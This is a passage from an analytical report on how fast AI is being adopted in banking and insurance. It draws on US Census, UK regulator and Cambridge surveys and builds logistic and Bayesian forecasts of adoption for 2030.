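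The old Census series gives a better estimate of how fast AI is spreading in finance. The share of firms using AI rose by 9.3 points, or 127%, in the year to September 2025, which implies an increase from about 7.3% to 16.6%. That is a logistic speed of 0.93, well above the 0.56 for all firms. At 0.93, adoption would climb from 10% to 90% in 4.7 years. Small-business credit scoring took almost the same time, 4.8 years, but that figure covers only large banks, while the Census figure covers firms of every size. The estimate also depends on a single year and counts only AI used in producing financial services, because the old question was narrower.

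If finance has kept pace with all firms since May on the logistic scale, its AI use rate would have reached about 40% by early October. The latest figures by firm size combine all sectors. Willison averaged the six surveys up to October 4, and the last row gives the same average for the national rates that Kent Applied lists.

| Employees | Share using AI in any business function |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
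| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |
| All firms | 23.3% |

The smallest firms use AI slightly more than those with five to 19 employees. This differs from earlier banking tools, which larger firms were nearly always more likely to adopt. Many of those tools had large fixed costs, whereas a sole trader can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. Allen also cites research showing that young firms, which tend to be small, are active AI users.

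AI use has risen most among large firms this year, from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October, while the rate for all firms rose by about five points. Weighting the October rates by each size class's share of employment gives about 34%. The true employment-weighted figure is probably higher, because this calculation treats a firm with 300 employees and one with 300,000 as equally likely to use AI.

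### The British regulators' surveys

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which between them supervise Britain's financial firms, have surveyed the industry four times.

| Survey | Responses | Subject | Share using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 106 | Machine learning | About 67% |
| 2022 | 71 | Machine learning | 58% |
| 2024 | 118 | AI, with questions on generative AI for the first time | 75% |
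| 2026 | 196, of which 105 completed the full survey | AI, with detailed questions on agents | 86% |

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives AI adoption figures for 2022 and 2024. For 2026, DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports 86% adoption, as does Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026).

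The share of surveyed firms using machine learning fell by nine points between 2019 and 2022, but financial firms had almost certainly not given it up. A smaller and different group of firms answered in 2022, and with 71 responses, chance alone could move the result by about 11 points in either direction even if the firms were a random sample. The later rises should be read with similar caution, and the regulators warned in 2026 that changes in respondents and scope limit comparisons between years.

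The mix of firms surveyed can also affect the overall adoption rate. Tech Monitor reported that 95% of insurers in the 2024 survey used AI. If, hypothetically, 71% of the other firms did, the overall rate would be 75% in a sample with 15% insurers and 78% in one with 30%.

The technology has also changed. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind generative AI, accounted for 17% of the uses that firms reported in 2024. In 2026 generative AI accounted for 56% of reported AI systems. A logistic curve through 58%, 75% and 86% has a speed of about 0.37, which implies about 12 years to go from 10% to 90%. But that curve combines the end of an old tool's spread with the first few years of a new one's. Many of the firms counted in 2022 were using statistical models that have little to do with the assistants and agents they bought later. A forecaster needs a separate curve for each,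 which the regulators' headline totals don't provide.

The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, far below the 75% from the regulators' survey months earlier. The regulators surveyed only banks, insurers and other supervised firms. Across the economy, large firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of small ones. The 54-point gap resembles the one between the American surveys, and a forecast for "UK finance" would have to specify which population it covers.

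### Agents and how much they may do

The 2026 survey covered AI agents in more detail than any earlier one. Among the 105 firms that completed it, 80% (84 firms) had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The 91 firms that did not complete it may have been less likely to have agents, since a firm with little AI has less reason to work through detailed questions about it. If none of them had any, the share among all 196 respondents was 43%. It cannot have been above 86%, the share using any AI.

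Deployment also covers very different amounts of freedom. Firms could report more than one level.

| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for some actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

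The last row represents two firms. Even if the 105 firms were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%, which is too wide a range for fitting a curve. A forecaster can say that broad autonomy is rare, but not how fast it is growing.

What firms use agents for matters as much as how much freedom the agents have. Agents were most common in office work and coding. Only 16% of firms used them for automated messages to customers, though this would rise to 34% if firms carried out their plans. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. These uses are the closest to a supervised decision, so a forecast about them should start in single digits rather than at 80%.

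Third parties provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35%. Still, 40% of firms said information security and operational resilience were major constraints on using outside AI, and 34% cited poor visibility into how it works. Greater use of suppliers also makes a bank's own count of its AI systems less certain, because a supplier can add AI to software the bank already has.

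### The Cambridge survey

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* covers financial firms and the authorities that supervise them, in many countries. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, part of the University of Cambridge's business school, worked on it with the Bank for International Settlements, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum. Private Banker International reported that more than 80% of firms used AI to some extent and 52% were experimenting with agentic AI.

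"To some extent" is a low bar, so the 52% may include firms that have only run a pilot. The European insurers' 65% for generative AI could likewise include firms with nothing in production. Yet the 52% is well below the 80% of British firms that had deployed agents, even though deployment is a later stage than experiment. The gap could arise because the British survey is newer, because its figure comes from 105 firms in one country with a large financial center, or because the two surveys may distinguish agents from assistants differently. The two figures can't be used as points on one curve.

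Fintechs, companies built around financial technology, were ahead of established firms in using AI. SME Finance Forum's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a summary of the findings, also describes current use as concentrated in internal operations. The fintechs' lead is what we would expect from the obstacles in pilots, because a fintech can build its systems around AI from the start, while a bank has to connect it to decades-old records. Among banks, by contrast, the largest usually moved first. A count of firms that included many fintechs would overstate how much of the industry's business AI touches, because established firms still have most of the customers and money.

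Supervisors were further behind, with 48% of the 130 authorities surveyed still exploring AI or not engaged with it. That figure describes authorities' own use of AI and doesn't measure how strictly they regulate. Their inexperience may still affect regulatory friction, since an authority that has rarely used AI could take longer to examine a bank's models, or could leave them alone because it lacks staff who understand them.

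### Which figures can be compared

Rows in the table with the same letter count the same kind of unit under the same or nearly the same definition, so a forecaster may compare them. A dash means no other row is a safe comparison. The E rows need the most caution because different firms answered each time. The last B row is provisional because it uses the "Super Intelligence" wording.

| Survey | Date | Unit counted | What counted as use | Figure | Compare |
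|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, all sectors | September 2025 | Firms | AI in producing goods or services | 10% | A |
| Census, finance and insurance | September 2025 | Firms | AI in producing goods or services | 17% | A |
| Census, all sectors | End of 2025 | Firms | AI in any business function | 18% | B |
| Census, finance and insurance | End of 2025 | Firms | AI in any business function | 30% | B |
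| Census, all sectors | Early May 2026 | Firms | AI in any business function | 19.8% | B |
| Census, finance and insurance | Early May 2026 | Firms | AI in any business function | 33.9% | B |
| Census, all sectors | Early October 2026 | Firms | AI in any business function | 24.6% | B |
| Census, 250 or more employees | October 2026, six-survey average | Firms | AI in any business function | 40.7% | B |
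| Census, all sectors | Early November 2026 | Firms | "SI" in any business function | 25.0% | B |
| Census, all sectors | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms, weighted by employment | AI in any business function | 32% | — |
| Atlanta Fed executives | November 2025 | Firms, weighted by employment | Any of seven AI technologies | 78% | — |
| Atlanta Fed executives | November 2025 | Firms, weighted by employment | Large language models | 54% | — |
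| US workers, all sectors | November 2025 | Workers | Generative AI for their job | 41% | D |
| US workers, finance | November 2025 | Workers | Generative AI for their job | 63% | D |
| UK regulators | 2022 | Responding financial firms | Machine learning | 58% | E |
| UK regulators | 2024 | Responding financial firms | Any AI | 75% | E |
| UK regulators | 2026 | Responding financial firms | Any AI | 86% | E |
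| UK regulators, full survey | 2026 | Responding financial firms | AI agents deployed | 80% | — |
| UK regulators, full survey | 2026 | Responding financial firms | Agents with broad autonomy | 2% | — |
| UK government | Early 2025 | Finance and real estate firms | AI adopted | 21% | — |
| Cambridge, worldwide | 2026 | Responding financial firms | AI used to some extent | Over 80% | — |
| Cambridge, worldwide | 2026 | Responding financial firms | Experimenting with agentic AI | 52% | — |

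## Whether AI should spread faster than earlier tools

Forecasters can take AI's current adoption level from surveys, but they have to estimate its speed from earlier tools. The few earlier tools with good records took about four to five years to reach half of the firms or loans counted. Some researchers expect AI to spread faster than that and others expect it to spread at the same pace, partly because they look at different parts of the adoption curve. AI could start spreading sooner, spread faster once it starts, or level off at a higher share, and evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

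### The case for a faster spread

Banks had to buy, install and stock cash machines, but they already have the computers and internet connection they need to use a language model. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) name existing infrastructure and ease of use among the reasons for what they call AI's unprecedented adoption speed. They report that 40% of US employees used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2023. The internet took around five years to reach a level of use that AI reached in two, and personal computers took 20 years from their mass-market launch to reach most American homes.

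Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the figures come from others. The polling firm Gallup surveyed the employees, and the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared AI's spread with the internet's. The choice of comparisons does more than the figures to make AI look exceptional. Electricity and personal computers needed wiring or expensive equipment, while many lenders and insurers got credit scores from a credit bureau.

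On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, a rise from 20% to 40% in two years is a speed of 0.49, which means it takes nine years to go from 10% to 90%. Small-business credit scoring took 4.8 years to cover the same range at large banks. The comparison is loose because the AI figure counts workers and the credit scoring figure counts firms, but it gives no sign that AI is spreading unusually fast.

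AI's lead over the internet could come from an earlier start rather than faster spread. Suppose an older technology went from 1% to 40% of users in five years, and AI is at 40% after two. If AI is spreading at the same speed but had a three-year head start, it will need another 3.1 years to reach 90%. If it also began at 1% and spread faster, it will need only 1.2 years. At that speed, the rise from 20% to 40% would have taken less than six months, but it took two years in Gallup's figures, so an earlier start fits the data better.

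Employees can also start using AI before their employers decide whether to adopt it. *This Time Is Different* (2026), a study of 4.8 million scientific publications, found that generative AI spread through the sciences faster and more broadly than two earlier waves of AI, deep learning and natural language processing. This evidence doesn't come from a company selling AI, but scientists seldom need permission to try a new tool, while bank staff often do. JPMorgan Chase and several other large banks restricted their employees' use of ChatGPT within months of its release. Even loan officers who can draft letters with a chatbot can't adopt a credit model on their own.

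Another argument for faster spread is that one AI system can serve many tasks. Lenders needed new evidence that credit scoring worked for each type of loan, and it took years to move from credit cards to mortgages. A language model can both summarize a claim file and compare two contracts, so a firm that has signed with a vendor and connected its data can skip those steps for the second task. Each use that regulators supervise still needs its own validation or price filing, so the saving is mostly limited to office work.

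AI may even help to spread itself. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI could work out how to use a new technology, as skilled workers once did. AI's gains in coding make this plausible, because much of the delay at banks and insurers comes from old systems. But faster integration saves little time when a legal review runs alongside it. Appel and colleagues also found that complex uses depend on giving a model the right context, which for some firms means costly work on their data.

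The strongest numerical evidence for faster spread is about what models can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

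AI models are improving much faster than any earlier tool in banking or insurance did. Better models should make more projects worth starting, and Griliches found that farmers switched to hybrid corn faster where it was more profitable. Appel and colleagues found that Anthropic's business customers were not very sensitive to price and that their most common tasks tended to cost more than the rare ones, so capability may matter more to them than price. Rapid improvement can also slow adoption, because a bank that expects a much better model in six months has a reason to wait, and each new version may need another round of validation.

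Some writers go further and doubt that history is much of a guide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls historical analogies of limited value for predicting when AI will match human general intelligence, because nothing like it has happened before. It also separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society, which may run on different timelines. Procurement departments may therefore buy AI much as they bought earlier tools, even if its capabilities are unprecedented.

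### Time to first use and depth of use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, has the broadest data on whether technologies now spread faster than they once did. It estimates how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies had shorter lags. The average lag was more than a century for steam and motor ships and under ten years for the internet.

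These lags measure how long it took for a technology to be first used in each country. They support an early start for AI, but a bank in New York could use ChatGPT on the day of its release, so a US forecast should not assume any further gain from shorter lags. They don't measure how quickly a technology spreads from one bank to the next within a country.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries' adoption lags had moved closer to those of rich countries, while the gap between the two groups in how intensively they used the technologies had widened. Differences between countries are only a rough guide to differences between banks, but the distinction between adopting a technology and using it intensively applies to both. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan contrasts the 40% of American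 adults who used generative AI with the 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours in which people used it.

### The case for the usual pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI will follow the historical pattern in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the creation of products, adoption by users, and diffusion through the economy, and argue that something limits how fast each stage can go. Turning an impressive model into a reliable product takes time, people need time to learn to use it, and organizations and laws change even more slowly. They expect transformative economic effects to take decades.

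*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about slow diffusion, because better models won't remove the barriers to it. People who expect a faster spread disagree mainly on this point. Capability data can't settle it, since both sides accept that capabilities are growing quickly. A better test would be whether firms that get a stronger model put AI into production sooner than similar firms that don't.

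One historical analogy is the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, after they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory floor. An insurer that gives adjusters a chatbot is at a similar first step. To gain more, it might have to merge departments, retrain staff and decide which claims don't need human review. Institutions that help firms adopt AI told the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, in interviews that managers tend to underestimate such changes.

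The need to reorganize limits how deeply a firm uses AI more than whether it uses AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale of decades is therefore compatible with a survey in which 80% of British financial firms have deployed agents, and their essay is not a reason to lower the predicted share of firms that adopt AI.

Someone also has to answer for errors. A Fortune article on India argued that technologies stall when institutions push uncertainty and liability onto individuals, and that AI projects remain pilots until an institution clearly takes responsibility. Banks are better placed than most firms because model risk management already requires them to decide who checks each model, but this duty also gives them reason to keep a person in charge of decisions. Only 2% of the British firms had agents that acted with little human involvement.

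Hard-to-check work is another reason to expect delay. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and works best when a computer can check them, as in coding and mathematics. The Newsroom America article *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Much of the work in banks and insurers is similarly hard to check. Software can verify that a model copied the right date from a form, but a lender learns whether a loan was sound only years later, and experienced adjusters can disagree about a fair settlement.

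*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI measured and 41 times what Google measured. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's rate real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months. If Naam is right that the gap is growing, the delay will lengthen. Both companies have unusually skilled users and modern systems, so a bank could be further behind, although many of its tasks are simpler than research.

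Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the argument after another year of rapid progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They also argue that bottlenecks need not be permanent. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, they want to know how to make testing faster. States could likewise remove much of the wait for price filings by moving from prior approval to file and use, without changing the technology.

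### Why the spread may be slower or uneven

Nearly every firm can now buy access to the same models. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) argues that differences in results must therefore come from differences in firms' capacity to absorb outside technology. That claim is too strong for banks and insurers, which also face different rules, but differences in capacity would still flatten the industry's adoption curve. If well-prepared firms adopt in two years and badly prepared ones in ten, adoption across both groups combined rises more slowly than in either group alone.

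The opacity of complex models may keep AI out of some decisions for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals and found that most relied on regression or similarly simple, decades-old techniques. They give safety as a major reason, because developers find it harder to anticipate how a complex model will fail. For example, a tool from the health records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Insurers' continued use of linear models for pricing fits this pattern, but price regulation would have the same effect.

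Dependence on a few vendors could speed up or slow down adoption. According to the Brookings Institution, competition regulators have warned that foundation models can strengthen a few companies' control over computing power, cloud services and data. A bank may hesitate to build its lending around a supplier that can raise prices or withdraw a model, and one supplier's failure could stop projects at many banks at once. But the dominance of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac sped up automated underwriting, though an AI vendor has less leverage than they did because it doesn't buy the bank's loans.

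The cost of fitting a system to each firm can also limit how far AI eventually spreads. A separate Brookings article on computer vision found that far more uses were technically possible than were worth paying for, because each business needs customization. Language models probably need less of it, since users can instruct them in plain words, but a small insurer still has to supply its own policy terms and claims rules.

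The possibility of a boom and bust has a mathematical model behind it. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, simulated a network of ten related technologies, each linked to an average of five others. For each technology they tracked supply (x), demand (y), investment (z) and the ceiling on demand (u). With a prime marking a rate of change, their equations are:

x′ = c₁z − c₂x

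y′ = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

z′ = αxy − c₃z

u′ = σ × (the lead of related technologies, or zero if they have none)

Investment creates supply, supply satisfies demand, and sales attract more investment at a rate set by α. Demand recovers along a logistic curve towards its ceiling. The ceiling rises at a rate set by σ when related technologies are ahead. The other letters are constants.

For a single technology with a fixed ceiling, demand stabilized when α was between 0.001 and 0.005 and oscillated when α was higher. In the network, with α at only 0.001, raising σ from 0.001 to 0.005 produced irregular booms and busts, and demand eventually collapsed to zero. This instability began sooner in networks where a few technologies had most of the links.

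The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The network contains no firms, regulators or contracts. Every technology has the same constants, and a ceiling can rise but never fall. Demand disappears when supply meets it and then returns, as hunger does after a meal, whereas a bank that has installed a system normally keeps it. Roman and Bertolotti chose the constants to illustrate typical behavior and did not fit them to data. They compared the results with real booms only by eye, using sales of non-fungible tokens, digital collectibles whose market collapsed.

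The model shows how overinvestment could destabilize a market, but it doesn't estimate the probability or date of an AI bust. Mortgage lenders' response to the dot-com crash is a more useful precedent, since they invested less in going online but kept the online systems they already had. A similar bust in AI would probably pause new adoption without reversing much existing use.

### Testing a framework that sorts sectors

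*Decoding AI Diffusion* (Hodak, Lakhani and Cheng, 2025) offers a way to predict which sectors will adopt advanced AI first. The report, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, came out of the spring 2025 round of the SPAR research fellowship. It lists 15 factors in five categories: technological readiness, workforce, investment, competition and regulation. It marks each factor as speeding or slowing diffusion.

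Their worked example compares high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell securities in fractions of a second, with retail banking. They expect high-frequency trading to change quickly because it is already digital and highly competitive. They expect retail banking to change more slowly and unevenly because of its old systems, heavier regulation and cautious culture. They do not apply the framework to insurance. Records of earlier tools allow a rough test of six factors in both industries.

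| Factor | Predicted effect | What happened in banking and insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Digital maturity | Faster | Fintechs lead established firms, and old systems delay pilots |
| Competition | Faster | Rivalry spread insurance scores, but banks in concentrated markets got cash machines sooner |
| AI skills | Faster | Insurers name a lack of skills as a hurdle, but nobody has measured the delay |
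| Public investment | Faster | Payments sped up hospital records; American banks and insurers have had no equivalent |
| Regulatory burden | Slower | Price filings delay coverage of all states more than an insurer's first use |
| AI-specific rules | Slower | The EU's treatment of existing systems rewards launching before December 2027 |

Competition and AI-specific rules can have the opposite effect on adoption from the one predicted, at least for a time. Digital maturity predicts adoption better within finance than across the economy. The OECD (2025) found that makers of transport equipment were highly digital but had relatively little AI patenting or exposure to AI.

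The framework also leaves out the factors that mattered most in the records. It doesn't include firm size, although large firms adopted nearly every earlier tool first. It also omits powerful trading partners, such as the mortgage buyers, and the need for customers' consent, which held back telematics.

The framework also doesn't weight its factors. Car insurers compete hard on price, which should put them ahead of life insurers in adopting AI, but many states make them wait for approval of new prices, which should put them behind. In the NAIC surveys, car insurers were ahead, 88% to 58%. The opposite result would also have fit the framework, so it works as a checklist of things to look up but can't supply a number for a forecast.

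### Turning the arguments into adjustments

The table gives each argument's most likely effect on the curve and the evidence for its size.

| Argument | Adjustment | Evidence for its size |
|---|---|---|
| No new hardware | Earlier start, by about three years compared with the internet | Surveys of workers in all industries |
| Employees begin on their own | Earlier start for office tools, none for supervised decisions | Fast spread in science, no separate estimate for finance |
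| One system serves many tasks | Shorter delay between a firm's first use and its next | None |
| AI helps with integration | Shorter pilots | None |
| Rapid gains in capability | Higher speed and ceiling, with some delay from waiting | Good data on capability, none on how adoption responds |
| Firms must reorganize | Lower ceiling on depth of use, little change in first use | Share of work hours, history of electrification |
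| Someone must answer for errors | Lower ceiling on use without human approval | One British survey |
| Results are hard to check | Later start, by 18 months or more | Research work at two AI companies |
| Models are opaque | Lower ceiling in pricing and refusals | Low current use, which regulation could also explain |
| A few vendors dominate | Small chance of a pause at many firms at once | None |
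| Boom and bust | Some chance of a pause in new adoption | An uncalibrated model and the dot-com precedent |

The lack of new hardware and employees' head start both explain the same early rise in AI use reported in worker surveys, so a forecaster who raises the estimate separately for each would count that rise twice.

Speeds taken from current data carry the same risk. The old Census series implies a 4.7-year climb for finance and insurance. That is about as fast as credit scoring spread among large banks, even though most firms in the sector are small, so adoption has probably sped up somewhat. But that speed already reflects the low cost of starting and the obstacles firms have met so far, so anyone who uses it should adjust only for likely changes, such as a new rule or a bust.

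No current data series is long enough to estimate how fast AI that approves loans, sets premiums or denies claims is spreading, so the forecast has to start from the records of earlier tools. The adjustments with at least some data behind them suggest that adoption will start later and level off at a lower share of firms. The data don't yet justify forecasting faster growth once adoption starts, but rapid gains in capability are a good reason to widen the range on the fast side.

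## Building and testing the forecast

The two forecasts here are for 2030. The British one is the share of firms answering the Bank of England and FCA survey in July 2030 that will report using any AI. The American one is the share of US car insurers with more than $75 million in annual premiums that, in autumn 2030, will let an AI model set a price or approve or deny a claim in their ordinary business. The American forecast follows the NAIC's 2021 survey in not counting linear models as AI.

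### How fast AI has spread among British firms

Speeds are easiest to compare in logits. The logit of a share is the natural logarithm of the number of users per non-user:

logit(y) = ln(y / (1 − y))

A share of 50% has a logit of 0, and a share of 90% has a logit of 2.2. On this scale a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% becomes a straight line, and its slope is the speed b.

| Survey | Firms using AI | Users per non-user | Logit | Gain per year |
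|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 58% | 1.4 | 0.32 | — |
| 2024 | 75% | 3.0 | 1.10 | 0.39 |
| 2026 | 86% | 6.1 | 1.82 | 0.36 |

The average gain is 0.37 logits a year. At that rate, adoption would take about 12 years to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with 4.8 years for small-business credit scoring. The small slowdown between the two periods may not be real, because both gains come to 0.37 if the surveys are dated by publication (October 2022, November 2024 and October 2026).

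The 12 years may understate how fast individual AI tools spread, because the survey counts any use of AI. Suppose half of all firms have a use for fraud models, and the other half have no use for AI until language models arrive. Each group takes 4.8 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, but the first reaches 50% in 2015 and the second in 2024. Adoption across all firms then takes 12 years to make the same rise. It would reach 57% in 2022 and 75% in 2024, almost exactly as in the surveys, but 93% in 2026, well above the recorded 86%.

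Different firms also answered each survey. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) reported a rise from 67% in 2019 to 72%, but the 72% included firms still developing their first system. Only 58% of firms were already using machine learning. A forecaster who starts from 2019 therefore gets a speed of only 0.16 and a climb of 28 years.

### Past speeds as a starting point

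The reference class for both forecasts is the set of earlier analytics tools in banking and insurance whose speed can be worked out.

| Tool | 10% to 90% | Speed in logits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Car insurance scores, large insurers | At most 6.8 years | At least 0.65 |
| Small-business credit scoring, large banks | 4.8 years | 0.92 |
| Desktop Underwriter, measured against its ceiling of 60% to 64% | 3.0 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.5 |

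These speeds provide the prior, the set of probabilities a forecaster holds before looking at current data. To keep the arithmetic short, the prior here has only four speeds: 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The upper two cover most of the recorded range and together get 65% of the probability. No tool in the table was as slow as the lower two, but they get 35% because the records leave out failures and most small firms, and because slow tools such as telematics do exist.

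The British forecast needs no adjustment for regulation. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019) found that firms did not see regulation as a barrier to machine learning and named old IT systems and limited data as the biggest constraints. By 2022 almost half said that some financial rules constrained them, but old systems still ranked first. Such rules can keep a model out of lending without stopping the same bank from using AI in its IT department, and one use is enough for the bank to count as an adopter. AI's low starting cost needs no adjustment either, because the 86% already includes its effect.

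### Updating on the British surveys

The forecaster uses Bayes' rule to revise probabilities when data arrive. For each possible adoption speed, the forecaster multiplies its prior probability by the probability of the observed data at that speed, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A speed that seemed likely beforehand becomes less likely if the observed data are improbable at that speed compared with the others.

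Here the fit of each speed is:

fit = exp(−½ × ((0.37 − speed) / 0.15)²)

This equals 1 for a speed that matches the surveys exactly and falls towards 0 as the gap widens. The 0.15 is the standard error of the 0.37, which is the typical size of its error. It would be about 0.08 if the surveys were random samples. Nearly doubling it to allow for the changing mix of firms is a judgment.

| Speed | Prior | Fit | Prior × fit | Updated probability | Share using AI in July 2030 |
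|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.53 | 0.053 | 17% | 93% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 0.98 | 0.245 | 81% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 0.016 | 0.007 | 2% | 99% |
| 1.2 | 25% | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | Under 1% | Over 99% |

The last column adds four years of growth to the 2026 logit of 1.82. Weighting the column's values by the updated probabilities gives 96%. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) reports that the 2026 survey was due to close on July 31.

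That result assumes that every firm will eventually use AI, which is a ceiling of 100%. Many of the firms without machine learning in 2022 said it was not a priority given their size, scope or focus. In 2024, use ranged from 95% of insurers to 57% of financial market infrastructure firms, according to the Bank of England. A curve through the 2022 and 2026 figures reaches 93% in 2030 with a ceiling of 95%, and 90% with a ceiling of 90%. If the ceilings of 100%, 95% and 90% have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the forecast falls to 94%.

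The forecast is therefore 94%, with an 80% range of 88% to 98%, meaning the forecaster thinks the result has an 80% chance of falling between those figures. The lower end is just below the lowest ceiling, to allow for another change in who answers.

### What the method would have predicted for 2026

The 2026 survey allows a test of the calculation, because a forecaster in late 2024 could have run it on the 2022 and 2024 surveys. With only two surveys, the standard error roughly doubles, to 0.3.

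| Method, using data up to 2024 | Forecast for 2026 | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| No change since 2024 | 75% | −11 |
| Firms' own plans, read off partway | 82% | −4 |
| Straight line in logits | 87% | +1 |
| Past speeds, updated on the two surveys | 88% | +2 |
| Past speeds alone | 92% | +6 |

Updating removed most of the error that came from relying on earlier tools alone. The ranking of the three best methods means little, because chance can move the result of a survey of 196 firms by five points in either direction. The test is also easier than a real forecast, since anyone choosing the prior in 2026 already knows the outcome.

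### AI that sets prices or decides claims

The forecast for American car insurers starts from 5%, the share that approved claims with AI in 2021 (nine of 193). The published figure for pricing, 40%, includes insurers that were only planning or exploring the use of AI, so 5% is a minimum for the share using it in either claims approval or pricing.

The forecast keeps the same four speeds and prior probabilities, with two adjustments:

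- **Regulation.** Every speed is a quarter lower, to allow for state price filings. Nobody has measured their effect on adoption, so the size is a judgment.
- **How AI differs.** The ceiling is 80%, the share of car insurers that used, planned or explored AI in claims in 2021. Some insurers will keep a person in charge of every decision.

With t as the number of years since autumn 2021, the share of insurers is:

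share = 80% / (1 + e^−(−2.71 + speed × t))

There has been no later survey of car insurers to update this with. The nearest current figure is from Britain, where DIGIT reported that at most 9% of 105 firms used AI agents to approve customer outcomes or expected to within a year.

That figure should count only in part, because it concerns agents, and an insurer can decide claims with an older kind of model. In the 2024 British survey, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and does not involve agents, was the most common type of model, at 32% of uses. Some British firms were already using machine learning in general insurance pricing in 2019. The calculation therefore treats the British result as if only ten firms had answered and one had said yes. If the true share is s, the chance of that result is 10 × s × (1 −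 s)^9.

| Speed | Share in 2026 | Prior | Chance of one in ten | Prior × chance | Updated probability | Share in autumn 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 10% | 10% | 0.387 | 0.039 | 32% | 16% |
| 0.30 | 18% | 25% | 0.295 | 0.074 | 61% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 46% | 40% | 0.018 | 0.007 | 6% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 69% | 25% | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | Under 1% | 80% |

The weighted average for 2030 is 34%. The two fastest speeds get almost no weight because they imply that about half or more of car insurers already have such systems. That is hard to reconcile with the British figure or with the 2025 survey, in which no health insurer used AI to calculate rating factors.

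### How much the assumptions matter

The British forecast hardly moves when its assumptions change, unless the population changes too.

| Change to the British forecast | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Speed of small-business credit scoring | Over 99% |
| Speed since 2019 | 92% |
| Ceiling of 90% | 90% |
| All UK finance and real estate firms, starting from 21% in early 2025 | 66% |

With 86% of firms already using AI, adoption can rise by at most 14 points. The last row uses the same speed of 0.37 but starts from the government's broader survey. Its result differs from the main forecast by 28 points, far more than any change in speed or ceiling produces.

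The American forecast is much less stable.

| Change to the American forecast | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Start from 10% in 2021 | 41% |
| No slowdown from regulation | 41% |
| Ceiling of 100% | 36% |
| Ceiling of 40%, the share interested in AI pricing in 2021 | 29% |
| Reference class of slow tools, with the two lowest speeds equally likely | 27% |
| British figure counted in full, as 9 firms of 105 | 17% |
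| British figure ignored | 61% |
| British figure ignored, and insurers whose AI sets settlement amounts also counted | 74% |

The main uncertainty is how much weight to give a survey of British firms' agents when forecasting American insurers' use of models. Giving the British figure full weight produces a forecast of 17%, and giving it none produces 61%, whereas removing the ceiling adds two points. Asking American car insurers one new question would improve the forecast more than any refinement of the curve. Until then, a fair 80% range is 12% to 65%, slightly wider than the range produced by varying the weight of the British figure.

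### Whether firms' plans come true

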